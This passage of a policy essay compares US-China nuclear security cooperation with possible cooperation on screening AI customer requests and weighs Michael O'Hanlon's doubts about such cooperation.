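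Nuclear security cooperation needed little enforcement, because a broken promise did the other side little harm. Screening AI requests would need more, because a company that checks its customers carefully may lose them to a foreign rival that does not. Ports had an incentive to take part in the nuclear programme, since their containers cleared American customs faster. The two governments could offer a similar reward by buying AI services only from companies that pass the tests.

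Michael O'Hanlon supports most of Chan's ideas but doubts they will be enough unless the major powers act with a shared purpose. He ends his Brookings essay by saying, in what he calls a provocation, that China and Taiwan should find a settlement both can accept. The nuclear record suggests that cooperation can begin without such a settlement, as it did in 2010 despite an American arms sale to Taiwan. O'Hanlon's doubt applies better to the years after 2018, when the dispute between the US and China had spread to technology.
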